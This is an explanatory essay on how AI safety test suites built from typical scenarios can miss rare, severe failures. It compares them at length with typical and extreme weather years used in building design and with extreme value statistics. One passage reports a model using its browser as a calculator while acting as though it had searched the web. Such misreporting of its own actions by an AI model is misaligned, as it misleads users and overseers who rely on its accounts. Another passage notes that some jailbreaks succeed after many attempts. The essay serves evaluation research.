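# Do safety test suites built from typical scenarios miss the dangerous tails?

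## What is the tail of a test distribution?

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test it on a collection of prepared situations, called a test suite, then score what it does and count the failures. For a chat assistant, the situations are mostly prompts or unfinished conversations. For an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, they are jobs in a mock working environment. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

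Every test suite is a sample from a test distribution, the mix of situations from which developers draw or write their tests. The deployment distribution is the mix of situations the system meets in use, including how often each one occurs. A developer might test an assistant on 10,000 conversations before the public uses it in billions. Those proportions are roughly typical of the industry. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day for language models (the text-producing systems inside such assistants) in use.

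The tail of a distribution is its edge, where the rare situations lie. Most of these situations are harmless, but the ones that matter for safety have severe consequences. An example for a building is a week-long heat wave, and for the assistant, it might be a user having a psychotic episode who asks whether the neighbours are sending signals.

### Three ways to miss a dangerous case

A test suite can miss a dangerous case because it has too few tests, draws them from the wrong mix of scenarios, or triggers the failure without anyone recognising it.

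A test set can miss a failure simply because it is too small, even when its queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues, attributes this to deployment queries outnumbering test queries by orders of magnitude. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of containing such a case, while a billion conversations in deployment will contain about a thousand. The paper gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in deployment.

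Much larger samples can also miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real past conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, a method they call deployment simulation. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, the method could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

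More tests do not help if they come from a mix in which the dangerous case never occurs. Suites depart from the deployment distribution partly by design. Williams and colleagues say the industry usually tests with synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts that testers picked for being difficult, high in severity or adversarial. This adds tests for the parts of the tail that someone has already thought of, but leaves out the rest. It also makes the resulting failure rate a poor guide to how often failures will occur in use. A mix can also become outdated, because new tools, world events and the seasons change what people ask. Williams and colleagues roughly measured the effect of an outdated mix. Their predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they replayed recent traffic, and 2.44 when they replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and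 2024.

Recognition is the least visible of the three problems. The person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure makes mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Its first-pass filter discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations before they reached the main classifier. Human experts aren't fully reliable either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies to users in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

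Rarity also makes failures harder to grade. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, and that a grader is right 99% of the time on good and bad conversations alike. Among a million conversations, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. A grader also tends to find only what its instructions describe. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A suite with no grader for that behaviour could have elicited it many times without flagging it. Williams and colleagues later showed that an open-ended automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, though the behaviour was fairly common and so easy to catch.

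Running more tests solves the problem of having too few, but it doesn't correct a wrong mix of tests or a grader that can't detect failures.

### Rare inputs and severe outcomes

The rarity of a situation is separate from the severity of its outcome. A request to translate a knitting pattern into Faroese is very rare but harmless. An ordinary-looking prompt can occasionally have a severe outcome, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that many prompts have an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks that the model refuses on most attempts. A tester therefore has to look for both unusual situations in which the system often fails and common ones in which it very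 rarely fails.

Some unusual situations now have estimated frequencies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five of the first kind and one of the second. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week if ChatGPT has the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

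Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as an assistant confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. They rated the potential for harm from transcripts and could seldom see what the user did afterward. The risk varied widely by topic. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic, but under 1% of those conversations showed moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions the study tracked, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A suite of 10,000 conversations sampled in proportion to traffic would include about 4,000 on software, where this danger is smallest.

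An invented example shows what this does to a risk estimate. Let one conversation in 1,000 involve a user in acute crisis. Say the assistant fails in 1% of ordinary conversations, at a cost of 1 unit of harm each time, and in 5% of crisis conversations, at a cost of 1,000 units. Expected harm per conversation is then:

- from ordinary use, 0.999 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010 units
- from crises, 0.001 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.050 units

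Crises make up 0.1% of use but carry 83% of the expected harm. A test suite of 10,000 conversations in the same proportions as real use would include about ten crises. The expected number of crisis failures is one half, and the suite has about a 60% chance of showing none. If the assistant failed ten times as often in crises, expected harm would rise more than eightfold, but the overall failure rate would rise only from 1.004% to 1.049%, which is well within the noise of a sample this size.

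A condition that occurs in 0.1% of conversations accounts for most of the harm once the average conversation under it is more than about a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one. The difference in harm between a bad recipe and a death is larger than that. Insurers are familiar with this pattern. In their draft textbook *Extreme Values*, Smith and Weissman analyze 15 years of large claims by a multinational oil company. The largest of the 393 claims accounted for 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest for 55%.

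### Return levels and the shape of a tail

Engineers who design against floods, wind or heat describe the tail by return levels. The 100-year return level is the value exceeded once in 100 years on average. Smith and Weissman, writing about climate, define it more carefully as the value with a 1-in-100 chance of occurring in any one year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a given century is only about 63%. MUDE's *GPD*, a course text from Delft University of Technology, uses observations instead of years, defining the *m*-observation return level as the value exceeded on average once in *m* observations. Jones and colleagues use the same quantity for language models when they ask what elicitation probability the most dangerous 1 in *n* prompts reach.

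The return levels of most interest usually lie beyond the data. In Kelowna, British Columbia, the temperature reached 44.6°C on 30 June 2021, more than 5°C above the next-highest annual maximum between 1984 and 2022. A curve fitted to all the data can misjudge such extremes because everyday values dominate the fit. Furrer and Katz (2008), in *Improving the simulation of extreme precipitation events by stochastic weather generators*, fitted a standard curve, the gamma distribution, to a century of July rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado. The curve matched light and moderate rain acceptably but considerably underestimated the chance of heavy rain.

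Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such cases, ignores the everyday values. It sets a high threshold *u*, keeps only the observations above it, and measures how far each one exceeds it. For most distributions, whatever their shape in the middle, these excesses follow the generalised Pareto distribution, a single family of curves, more and more closely as the threshold rises, much as averages of many independent observations tend towards a bell curve. Smith and Weissman credit the statistician James Pickands with showing that this holds whenever the largest value in a growing sample, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution. Exceptions exist, but Furrer and Katz say that the result covers essentially any distribution.

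In symbols, the chance that an observation *X* overshoots the threshold by more than *y*, given that it passes the threshold at all, is approximately

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale parameter σ sets the typical size of an overshoot, and the shape parameter ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit at *u* − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail in which every further step of length σ divides the probability by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Each further step of length σ then divides the probability by a smaller factor than the step before, and very large values stay possible.

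To get a return level, multiply this by ζ, the share of all observations that pass the threshold, set the product equal to 1/*m*, and solve for the value:

$$x_m = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(m\zeta)^{\xi} - 1\right], \quad \text{or} \quad x_m = u + \sigma \ln(m\zeta) \ \text{ if } \xi = 0$$

Suppose every mistake by the assistant has a dollar cost, one conversation in 100 costs the user more than $50, and σ is $10. Only the shape varies in the table.

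| Shape ξ | Kind of tail | 1-in-1,000 value | 1-in-100,000 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Bounded (limit $83) | $67 | $79 |
| 0 | Exponential | $73 | $119 |
| 0.1 | Mildly heavy | $76 | $150 |
| 0.3 | Heavy | $83 | $281 |

The 1-in-1,000 values are fairly close together, and a test of 10,000 conversations should contain about ten cases at least that severe. At 1 in 100,000, the heavy tail's value is more than three times the bounded tail's, and the same test has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing any case at least that severe.

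These shapes are realistic for weather. MUDE's worked example for wave heights has a shape of −0.27. Furrer and Katz estimated about 0.1 for rainfall over the whole year at Pergamino, Argentina, and 0.29 for July at Fort Collins. But estimates of the shape are often imprecise, because few observations lie above a high threshold. Katz, in *Peaks Over Threshold Approach Under Nonstationarity*, fitted the distribution to hurricane damage in the United States between 1925 and 1995 and got a 95% interval for the shape of 0.06 to 1.57. The estimated 20-year return level was $17.6 billion, with an interval of $12.2 billion to $35.6 billion. The theory also requires a quantity that varies by degrees, because a record of only "passed" and "failed" has no overshoots to fit.

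### Why compare with buildings?

Building designers face a similar problem but have better data. To predict how a design will perform, engineers simulate the building over a year of hourly weather. They commonly use a typical meteorological year, which joins twelve real months, chosen as the most typical January, the most typical February and so on. Like a test suite, it is a small, convenient sample that stands in for decades of use. But weather stations keep long records. Furrer and Katz had a hundred years of daily rainfall for Fort Collins, and an engineer with a record like that can compare the typical year with it and measure what is missing. AI developers have nothing comparable. The traffic that Williams and colleagues analysed ran from August 2025 to March 2026, and OpenAI changed the model several times during that period.

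## How is a typical weather year built, and where do the extremes go?

The Test Reference Year, one of the earliest weather files for simulating American buildings, was a real calendar year chosen by a process of elimination. It came out in 1976 for 60 US locations. Lund (1975), in *Test Reference Year*, reproduces the selection rules proposed by the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. The rules require only the mean temperature of each month on record, and Lund estimated that applying them would take less than an hour.

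The engineer first marks the hottest and coldest January on record, the hottest and coldest February, and so on, 24 months in all. If exactly one year has no marked month, that is the test year. If several years are unmarked, the engineer also marks the second-hottest July, then the second-coldest January, and continues down a list ordered by importance for energy use until one unmarked year remains. If every year has a marked month, the engineer usually chooses a year whose only marked month is one of the less important ones.

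A longer record contains more rare weather, and the engineer discards more of it. Suppose that extreme months fall on years at random. With ten years of data, fewer than one year on average gets through the first round unmarked. With 27 years, roughly the length of the American records, about 11 do, and the engineer has to keep marking well past the second-hottest July.

Huang and Crawley (1996), in *Does It Matter Which Weather Data You Use in Energy Simulations?*, say that this tended to produce a particularly mild year without even the usual extremes. It did not always do so, because a month with a moderate mean can still contain an extreme week. In the Minneapolis test year, winter temperatures stayed above about −32°C 99% of the time, a slightly colder threshold than in any year from 1961 to 1990. When Huang and Crawley simulated an office building there, its energy costs were higher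 under the test year than under any of those 30 years.

### The Sandia method

In 1978 a team at Sandia Laboratories in Albuquerque replaced the single real year with twelve real months from different years. Their report, reprinted in the National Climatic Center's *Typical Meteorological Year User's Manual* (1981), lists three requirements for a typical year. Its values should occur about as often as they do in the long-term record, its days should follow one another as they often do at that place, and its temperature, sunshine and wind should be related as they are in nature. The team first tried to write equations for the weather. They could fit temperature well by itself, but not how the variables change together, and they had no way to decide whether an invented year was typical. Real months avoid the problem of relating the variables because they were measured together.

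The current American files descend from this method. Wilcox and Marion (2008), in *Users Manual for TMY3 Data Sets*, describe it for the third edition, TMY3, roughly as follows:

1. For every day on record, compute nine indices: the maximum, minimum and mean air temperature; the maximum, minimum and mean dew point, a measure of humidity; the maximum and mean wind speed; and the total solar radiation on a level surface.
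2. Take all the Januaries. For each index, measure how far each January's distribution of daily values lies from the distribution for all Januaries together. Combine the nine results in a weighted sum and keep the five Januaries with the lowest sums.
3. Rank these five candidates by how close their means and medians come to the long-term ones.
4. Examine the runs of consecutive warm, cool or dull days, and strike out candidates with unusual runs. The highest-ranked survivor is the typical January.
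5. Do the same for the other months, join the twelve winners, and smooth the readings for six hours on each side of every join.

For Albuquerque the 1978 team ended up with January 1958, February 1953, March 1965 and so on to December 1954.

The distance in step 2 is the Finkelstein-Schafer statistic, named after the two statisticians who proposed it:

$$FS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

Here *n* is the number of days in the month, and each δ is the gap between the candidate month's cumulative distribution and the long-term one at one of the month's daily values. A cumulative distribution gives the share of days at or below a given value. The Sandia team preferred this measure to matching the mean and standard deviation because two quite different distributions can have the same values for both.

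### Ten degrees that hardly count

Suppose the hottest day of a 30-day month reaches 36°C, and 99% of days in the long-term record are no hotter than that. At 36°C, the long-term cumulative distribution is 0.99, and the month's is 1 because none of its days are hotter. The hottest day therefore contributes δ = |0.99 − 1| = 0.01.

Now let that day reach 46°C, as hot as anything on record. Both distributions equal 1 at that point, so δ = 0. The other 29 terms stay as they were, and FS changes by

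$$\frac{0 - 0.01}{30} \approx -0.0003$$

The extra ten degrees make the month look very slightly more typical. A different convention for drawing the steps of the distribution could make it look slightly less typical instead, but the change would be no larger. The change is so small because a cumulative distribution turns temperatures into ranks, and a day that is already the hottest cannot rank any higher.

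In the Sandia team's figures for Albuquerque, daily maximum temperatures in January 1953 averaged 4.6°C above normal, and FS for that index was 0.252, about 750 times the change in the example. The maximum temperature carried only 1/24 of the total weight, so the change in the weighted sum would be about 0.000014. The Januaries ranked second to fifth had weighted sums of 0.054, 0.055, 0.056 and 0.057. Adding ten degrees to the hottest day would therefore have changed a month's sum by about a seventieth of the gap between neighbouring months in the ranking. A hotter afternoon also raises the day's mean temperature, but FS for that index is just as insensitive.

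The hot day has a little more influence in Step 3. It raises the month's mean maximum by a third of a degree but doesn't change the median. This usually makes the month less likely to be selected, though it can help a month that was otherwise too cool.

A long heat wave raises a month's FS, which makes the month less likely to be chosen. A 30-day month whose days are spread exactly as in the long-term record has an FS of about 0.02. If seven of its days are hotter than 99% of the record and the other 23 are spread as before, FS rises to about 0.10. The intensity of the heat on those seven days has almost no further effect, since passing the 99% level by ten degrees rather than one changes FS by at most about 0.002.

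Return levels depend on how far the highest values exceed a threshold, which FS discards. Some statistical checks measure the tail, but the Sandia method includes none of them. An AI test suite would have the same weakness if its developers judged it only by how closely its mix of topics matched real traffic. They could replace a mild crisis conversation with a life-threatening one without changing the match.

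### Long spells and volcanic years

FS also does not depend on the order of the days. Ten hot days in a row give the same value as ten hot days scattered through the month. The Sandia team saw that a month could match the long-term distribution and still have abnormally long runs of cloudy, warm or cool days, which strongly affect a solar heating system. They added the persistence rule to check for these runs.

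Under this rule, a warm run is a series of days with mean temperatures above the 67th percentile of the long-term record. A cool run is a series with mean temperatures below the 33rd percentile, and a dull run is a series with solar radiation below its 33rd percentile. The rule excludes the candidate month with the longest run, the one with the most runs, and any with no runs. This is the only step at which the method considers how long a spell of weather lasts.

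In Albuquerque, the 23 Januaries contained 127 runs of dull days, which lasted 1.9 days on average, but one lasted ten days or more. That run is a harder test than dozens of short ones for a house that relies on a tank of sun-heated water, yet it would have counted against its January if that month had been among the final five candidates. The persistence rule is sometimes looser in TMY3. Many stations had only 15 years of data, and where the rule eliminated all five candidates, Wilcox and Marion ignored it and took the month closest to the long-term mean and median.

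Choosing month by month also tends to make the yearly extremes smaller. Lund points out that the warmest day of a real Danish year may come in June, July, August or even May, depending on which month turns out hot. A year made of twelve typical months is unlikely to include an unusually hot month. And if July and August come from different years, a heat wave that ran from late July into August can be kept only in part.

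A third loss happens before any months are compared. The eruptions of El Chichón in Mexico in 1982 and Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 threw fine particles into the stratosphere, which noticeably reduced the sunlight reaching the United States. Wilcox and Marion excluded every month from May 1982 to December 1984 and from June 1991 to December 1994 as atypical. By their count, this cut a 30-year record to 24 years at best, and a 15-year record to 12. The previous edition, TMY2, covered only the first eruption. At most stations, Marion and Urban (1995), in *User's Manual*, also left the affected months out of the long-term distribution used to judge which months were typical.

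Wilcox and Marion exclude the months affected by volcanic eruptions because eruptions are rare, unpredictable and variable in strength, and so do not help describe the long-term climate. They acknowledge that designers may want to know an eruption's effects for a worst-case scenario. The exclusion is defensible for estimating average sunshine, though the 75 excluded months make up a fifth of the period from 1976 to 2005. But two or three dim years in a row are a serious risk for the owner of a solar plant, and the typical year omits them.

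### Weights for a purpose

No month is typical on every weather measure, so someone has to decide how much weight each measure gets. The Sandia team, working for designers of solar energy systems, wrote that the weights should depend on how the finished year will be used.

| Group of indices | Sandia, 1978 | TMY2 and TMY3 |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 4/24 (17%) | 4/20 (20%) |
| Dew point | 4/24 (17%) | 4/20 (20%) |
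| Wind speed | 4/24 (17%) | 2/20 (10%) |
| Solar radiation | 12/24 (50%) | 10/20 (50%) |

The two later editions divide the solar half equally between total radiation on a level surface and the direct beam. Marion and Urban added the beam as a tenth index, which cut the error in its annual total from roughly 4% to 2% at a sample of 20 stations. They also reduced the weight of wind, which matters less to buildings and solar collectors, so both manuals warn against using the files to simulate wind turbines.

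The choice of months can depend on what the typical year is for. When the Sandia team chose candidate years by wind speed alone, only one of the five for January in Albuquerque, 1958, was also on the solar list. Annual temperature totals are less sensitive to the weights. Marion and Urban compared the typical year's heating degree days, which add up how far each day's mean temperature falls below 18.3°C, with the 30-year average. The totals were within 5% of the average when solar radiation had half the weight and within 2.5% when it had none. Cooling degree days were within 9% in both cases.

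Changing the weights would not bring back the extremes. Even if air temperature had all the weight, the method would still select the month whose temperatures were closest to normal. Getting severe months from the same statistic requires reversing the ranking, as Crawley and Lawrie did in *Should We Be Using Just 'Typical' Weather Data in Building Performance Simulation?* for some of their extreme meteorological years.

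### What the typical year was meant to do

The people who made these files documented the files' limits. The rules for the Test Reference Year state that the chosen year is meant for comparing buildings or heating systems under the same weather, and is not typical enough to predict average energy use over several years. Lund wrote that nobody should expect absolute extremes from such a year, although events that happen five or ten times a year would be easy to find in it. The prefaces to the TMY2 and TMY3 manuals describe the files as "not suited for designing systems to meet the worst-case conditions" at a location.

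Within those limits the method works well. Crawley and Lawrie simulated an office building in five cities for every available year (23 to 55 per city), and the results for the typical years fell near the mean. Typical years can also retain moderately unusual days. In an experimental Finnish reference year, built month by month with a Danish method, 4% of days lay beyond levels that 5% of days should pass. Cal-Adapt's *Typical Meteorological Year 8760s* (2026), guidance for users of Californian climate data, describes a version still in use, which combines the most typical months of a 30-year period, chosen using ten weighted variables.

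In an early check, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin simulated a solar-heated house in Madison for each year from 1953 to 1974 and then for the typical year. The sun met 59.5% of the demand for heat and hot water in the typical year, against an average of 58.3% over the 22 real years, so a designer could rely on the typical year to compare two solar collectors. Using it to decide how much fuel to store would be a misuse. The house needed 58.5 gigajoules of back-up energy in the typical year and 73.1 in 1972, the worst of the real years. An owner who had stocked fuel for the typical year would have run out in 1972 with a fifth of the year's back-up need unmet.

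## What do building designers use when a typical year is not enough?

The most direct remedy is to simulate the building with the weather from every year on record. *Comparison of typical year and multiyear building simulations* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2017) reports 559 simulations of a seven-storey office in ten Chinese cities, using the real weather from 1960 to 2014 and the standard Chinese typical year for each city.

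The typical year matched long-term averages well. Its mean temperature was within 0.4°C of the long-term mean in every city, and the heating and cooling energy calculated from it ranged from 7.9% below the long-term average in Shanghai to 6.5% above it in Xi'an. The typical year was much less accurate for peak load, the highest rate of heating or cooling a building needs, which determines how large the equipment must be. The table gives peak cooling loads in watts per square metre of floor.

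| City | Typical year | Average real year | Highest real year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haikou | 137 | 122 | 143 |
| Beijing | 127 | 113 | 133 |
| Shanghai | 127 | 138 | 162 |
| Urumqi | 90 | 87 | 139 |
| Lhasa | 36 | 39 | 68 |

The typical year fell short of the highest cooling peak in all ten cities, by 4% in Haikou and 47% in Lhasa. For heating, the shortfall ran from 1% to 36%. Only one real year in Haikou had a higher cooling peak than the typical year, compared with 49 in Shanghai. Matching the bulk of the weather barely constrains the single hour that sets the peak, so whether a typical year contains a severe hour is largely luck. A cooling plant in Urumqi sized by the typical year would fall short by 49 watts per square metre in the worst year, or about 270 kilowatts for the whole building. The true peaks may have been higher, because Chinese stations took readings only every six hours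 before 2004 and the hours in between are interpolated.

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for a single building, since hundreds of simulations take minutes. It still matters for models of whole energy systems, which typically need several weather years to give accurate results, as Hu, Scholz and colleagues note in *Robustness of cost-optimal energy system designs*. Running a large model many times takes a lot of computing time. Long, complete weather records are also hard to get. For designers without one, Cui and colleagues estimate the highest annual energy use in 55 years by multiplying the typical year's use by 1.08 and adding 3.2 kilowatt-hours per square metre. For Shanghai this gives 46 kilowatt-hours per square metre, against a true maximum of 48.7. The formula fits the ten cities very closely, but mostly because a city that needs a lot of energy in one year needs a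 lot in every year. Cui and colleagues give no such formula for peak load.

### A hot summer that was milder than a typical one

British engineers chose a simpler method, testing a design against a single hot summer. Many British buildings have no air conditioning, so their designers need to know how many hours the rooms will overheat. In 2002 the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) began publishing Design Summer Years for this purpose. Each was the year with the third-hottest April to September on record, by mean temperature.

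This way of choosing a hot summer failed for some places. *Generating near-extreme Summer Reference Years (SRY) for building performance simulation* (Jentsch, Eames and Levermore, 2015) reports that a simulated building in Nottingham overheated for fewer hours in the Design Summer Year than in the typical year. The ranking ignored sunshine, which heats rooms through the windows. At one British site, the Design Summer Year had 20% less direct sun than the typical year. A high mean temperature can also come from months of mild warmth with few very hot days.

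The reverse error, passing over an otherwise ordinary summer that had a short, lethal heat wave, is more dangerous. The European heat wave of 2003 led to about 70,000 excess deaths, yet summers like 2003 often do not rank high by mean temperature, according to *A Review of Current and Future Weather Data for Building Simulation* (Herrera, Natarajan and colleagues, 2017).

Jentsch and colleagues proposed modifying the typical year instead of replacing it. Their method ranks real summers by degree hours above 18°C and takes the one at the 90th percentile. Degree hours count both how far and for how long the temperature exceeds that level. The method then sorts the daily maximum temperatures of that summer and the typical one from hottest to coolest and compares them pair by pair. A smooth curve fitted to the differences gives how many degrees to add to each hot day of the typical year. The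 method adjusts sunshine in a similar way, using a year chosen separately.

At all 14 British sites they tested, the modified year produced more overheating than the typical year, as intended. The test used one standard computer model built for checking software, so it does not show how well the method works for real buildings. The method also keeps the days in their original order, so if the typical year's hottest days are scattered, the modified year makes them hotter but has no long heat wave. Jentsch and colleagues were unsure whether their files would regularly contain a warm spell.

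CIBSE now supplies three hot years for each place. According to its *Technical Briefing* (2025), one is a moderate year whose heat events have a return period of 7 years, one has the most intense events, and one has the longest. CIBSE recommends using all three to assess the risk of overheating, and the typical year to estimate annual energy use.

### Extreme for which building?

In the United States, Crawley and Lawrie (2015) proposed the extreme meteorological year, or XMY, in *Rethinking the TMY*. Like a typical year, it joins twelve real months, but it uses the most extreme January, the most extreme February and so on. They built several versions from the weather of 1999 to 2013, choosing the extreme months by temperature, humidity, sunshine, rain or wind, and simulated five buildings in Washington. The table shows how much the extreme years changed each building's annual energy use.

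| Building | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | −13.3% | +14.5% |
| Fast-food restaurant | −7.2% | +5.6% |
| Medium office | −5.5% | +3.8% |
| Small office | −2.3% | +0.5% |
| Hospital | −2.2% | +0.7% |

Heating and lighting dominate the warehouse's energy use, so a cold winter affects it a lot. In the hospital, heating, cooling and fans make up only about 40% of the total, and medical and other equipment runs whatever the weather. Climate matters as much as the type of building. The medium office's range was −21.0% to +16.5% in Yellowknife, in northern Canada, and −0.6% to +10.1% in Dubai.

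These figures measure annual energy use, which is a poor guide to danger. A hospital's energy bill hardly changes in an extreme year, but if the cooling fails during a heat wave, its patients are far more vulnerable than a warehouse's stock.

Different systems can also have different worst years. Tan, Lee and Ferrari (2022), in *Extreme Climate Data Files for Design Resilience*, compared a supermarket and two office blocks in Australia and found that their heating and cooling needs rose and fell together reasonably well from year to year, but that extreme years for solar panels did not match extreme years for the buildings. The paper ranks years by output for solar panels and by consumption for buildings, so a year that only 1% of years exceed is excellent for the owner of the panels but very hard on a building.

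One extreme weather file may work for several similar buildings, but an engineer has to check this by simulating them. Developers who build an AI test suite from an earlier model's failures need similar caution, because a newer model with different weaknesses may fail on other cases.

### Why twelve worst months make an impossible year

The early extreme years also failed in some climates, though they worked in several others. This is partly because they combined the hottest January, the hottest February and so on, which rarely come from the same year. The combined year is more extreme than any real one.

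An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose a building needs cooling only from June to September. Each month averages 150 cooling degree days, with a standard deviation of 30, and the monthly totals are independent and normally distributed. In 30 years of data, the hottest June will typically have about 211 degree days, as will the hottest July, August and September. A summer made of these four months has about 845.

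Real summers average 600 degree days. Because hot and cool months partly cancel out, the standard deviation of summer totals is 60 rather than 120, and the hottest of 30 summers will have about 723 degree days. The artificial summer is 245 above average, about twice the 123 of the hottest real summer. The chance that all four record months fall in the same year is one in 27,000. If hot months tend to occur together, as they often do, the gap is smaller, but it disappears only if they always do.

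*Bounding long-term building energy performance with single-year extreme weather files* (Crawley, Fosas and Lawrie, 2025) corrects this by ranking months by degree days and choosing those at a set percentile instead of the hottest. In the example, four months with about 181 degree days each would add up to 723, the total for the worst real summer. Each of those months is at about the 85th percentile, roughly the fifth-hottest of 30, but four in a row are as rare as one extremely hot summer.

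Crawley, Fosas and Lawrie report that, with this method, a single artificial year can bound a building's heating or cooling energy to within 5 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. The relative size of that error depends on the climate. The Chinese office needed 145 kilowatt-hours of cooling per square metre in an average year in Haikou and 15 in Kunming, so an error of 5 would be about 3% of the cooling energy in Haikou and a third of it in Kunming.

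The rarity of such a year is harder to estimate. Tan and colleagues fitted a bell curve to 28 years of simulated energy use in Canberra and estimated a 1.4% chance that a given year's use would exceed that of 2017, which makes 2017 a 1-in-70-year event. But 2017 was the last year in their data, and cooling loads had risen by more than 20% over the period. Because the curve treats all the years as interchangeable, it makes a recent hot year look rarer than it now is.

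### The worst week

Even an extreme year that gets annual energy exactly right can leave out the worst week. Suppose every day of one July is 3°C warmer than normal, while another July has 24 normal days and a seven-day heat wave that is 10°C warmer than normal. The first July averages 3°C above normal and the second about 2.3°C, so a method that ranks months by mean temperature or total degree days will usually choose the first and leave out the heat wave.

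*Generation of representative meteorological years through anomaly-based detection of extreme events* (Tarkhan, Crawley and colleagues, 2025) searches the weather record for heat waves and cold spells and inserts them into a typical year. It detects them with temperature thresholds, extreme value theory, and a graph neural network, which is a learned model that looks for unusual patterns. In six climate zones, the new files doubled the number of hours in which people indoors would suffer thermal stress, but average energy use differed by only 6%, so a designer who looked only at energy use would see little difference between the new files and the typical ones.

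A year with an inserted heat wave still requires only one simulation, but it shows what happens during that heat wave, not how often to expect one. So a doubling of the hours of stress in such a year does not mean the hours will double over the building's life. A weather file built from recorded events also cannot contain a heat wave worse than any on record. Herrera and colleagues point out that the usual records of 20 to 30 years are too short to provide much information about events that come once in 50 or 100 years.

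### Is the typical year good enough?

The evidence supports using a typical year to estimate average energy use. Herrera and colleagues judge that in a climate like Britain's, where heating dominates, it gives reasonable results compared with averaging simulations of every year. Narowski and colleagues (2013), whose work Crawley and Lawrie review, concluded that giving unusual weights to the weather variables helped to predict maximum energy use, but that the ordinary method was sufficient for most purposes. Crawley and Lawrie recommend three simulations for each building, using a typical year, a hot year and a cold year.

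Jentsch and colleagues warn that designing for the most extreme weather on record can lead to buying oversized equipment for events that occur only once every 30 years or more.

Critics reply that a building that performs well on average can still fail in extreme weather. *Preparing for the Exceptional* (Ford, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Californian climate data service Cal-Adapt, cites the heat wave of August 2020, when the state's grid operator had to impose rotating power cuts on tens of thousands of people. During the Labor Day heat wave of 2022, which had an estimated return period of 450 years, Sacramento reached a record 46.7°C. Ford and colleagues found that an extreme heat profile for the city can be more than 8 to 11°C hotter than a typical one in the most critical periods. They recommend using extreme years alongside typical ones, but acknowledge that overestimating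 extremes adds needless cost.

Specifying what a weather file is for resolves most of this dispute, and official guidance now classifies the files by purpose. Cal-Adapt approves the typical year for estimating average annual energy use and for comparing energy systems. It advises against using a typical year for heat waves, cold spells, wildfires, power outages or several hazards at once, and against designing future buildings with one based on past weather.

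Cal-Adapt lists equipment sizing among the suitable uses of a typical year, but Cui and colleagues say the typical year is unfit for it. The Chinese results favour Cui and colleagues. The typical-year cooling peak was 4% too low in one city and 47% too low in another, so engineers cannot trust it to size a chiller unless they check it against real extremes.

There is no agreed method for extremes. Cal-Adapt's *Extreme Meteorological Year 8760s* (2024, revised 2026) offers two kinds of file, both built from climate model simulations. Its "Shock" year is meant for short events that drive up peak demand. For each calendar month, it uses the simulated month whose daily temperatures are furthest from the long-term distribution, whereas a typical year uses the closest. This keeps the natural sequence of days within each month, but the extreme may fall when demand is low. The Shock year also has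 both faults described above. Combining twelve extreme months makes it too severe for estimating annual energy use, and because each month is selected as a whole, a uniformly hot July can be chosen over one with a record week.

The "Persistence" year is meant to represent sustained stress. A planner picks a percentile, such as the 90th, and the file sets each hour of the year to that percentile of temperature for that hour. The planner can set the severity precisely, but the hours do not follow one another as real weather does. A year built at the 90th percentile would be hotter overall than almost any real year, though none of its afternoons would come near a record. Cal-Adapt warns that such a file is poorly suited to studies that depend on how an event unfolds, such as how a building heats up over several days without a cool night.

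## Can a weather generator produce extremes that the record lacks?

A weather generator is a model that produces artificial weather resembling the record. An engineer with 30 years of weather data can use one to simulate 10,000 more years, some of which will contain storms worse than any on record. How credible those storms are depends on how the generator works.

Many generators descend from one that C. W. Richardson published in 1981. As Furrer and Katz describe it, the generator builds its weather one day at a time:

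1. It decides whether the day is wet or dry. The chance of rain depends on whether it rained the day before. Statisticians call this a two-state Markov chain.
2. If the day is wet, it draws the amount of rain from a gamma distribution, regardless of how much fell on other days.
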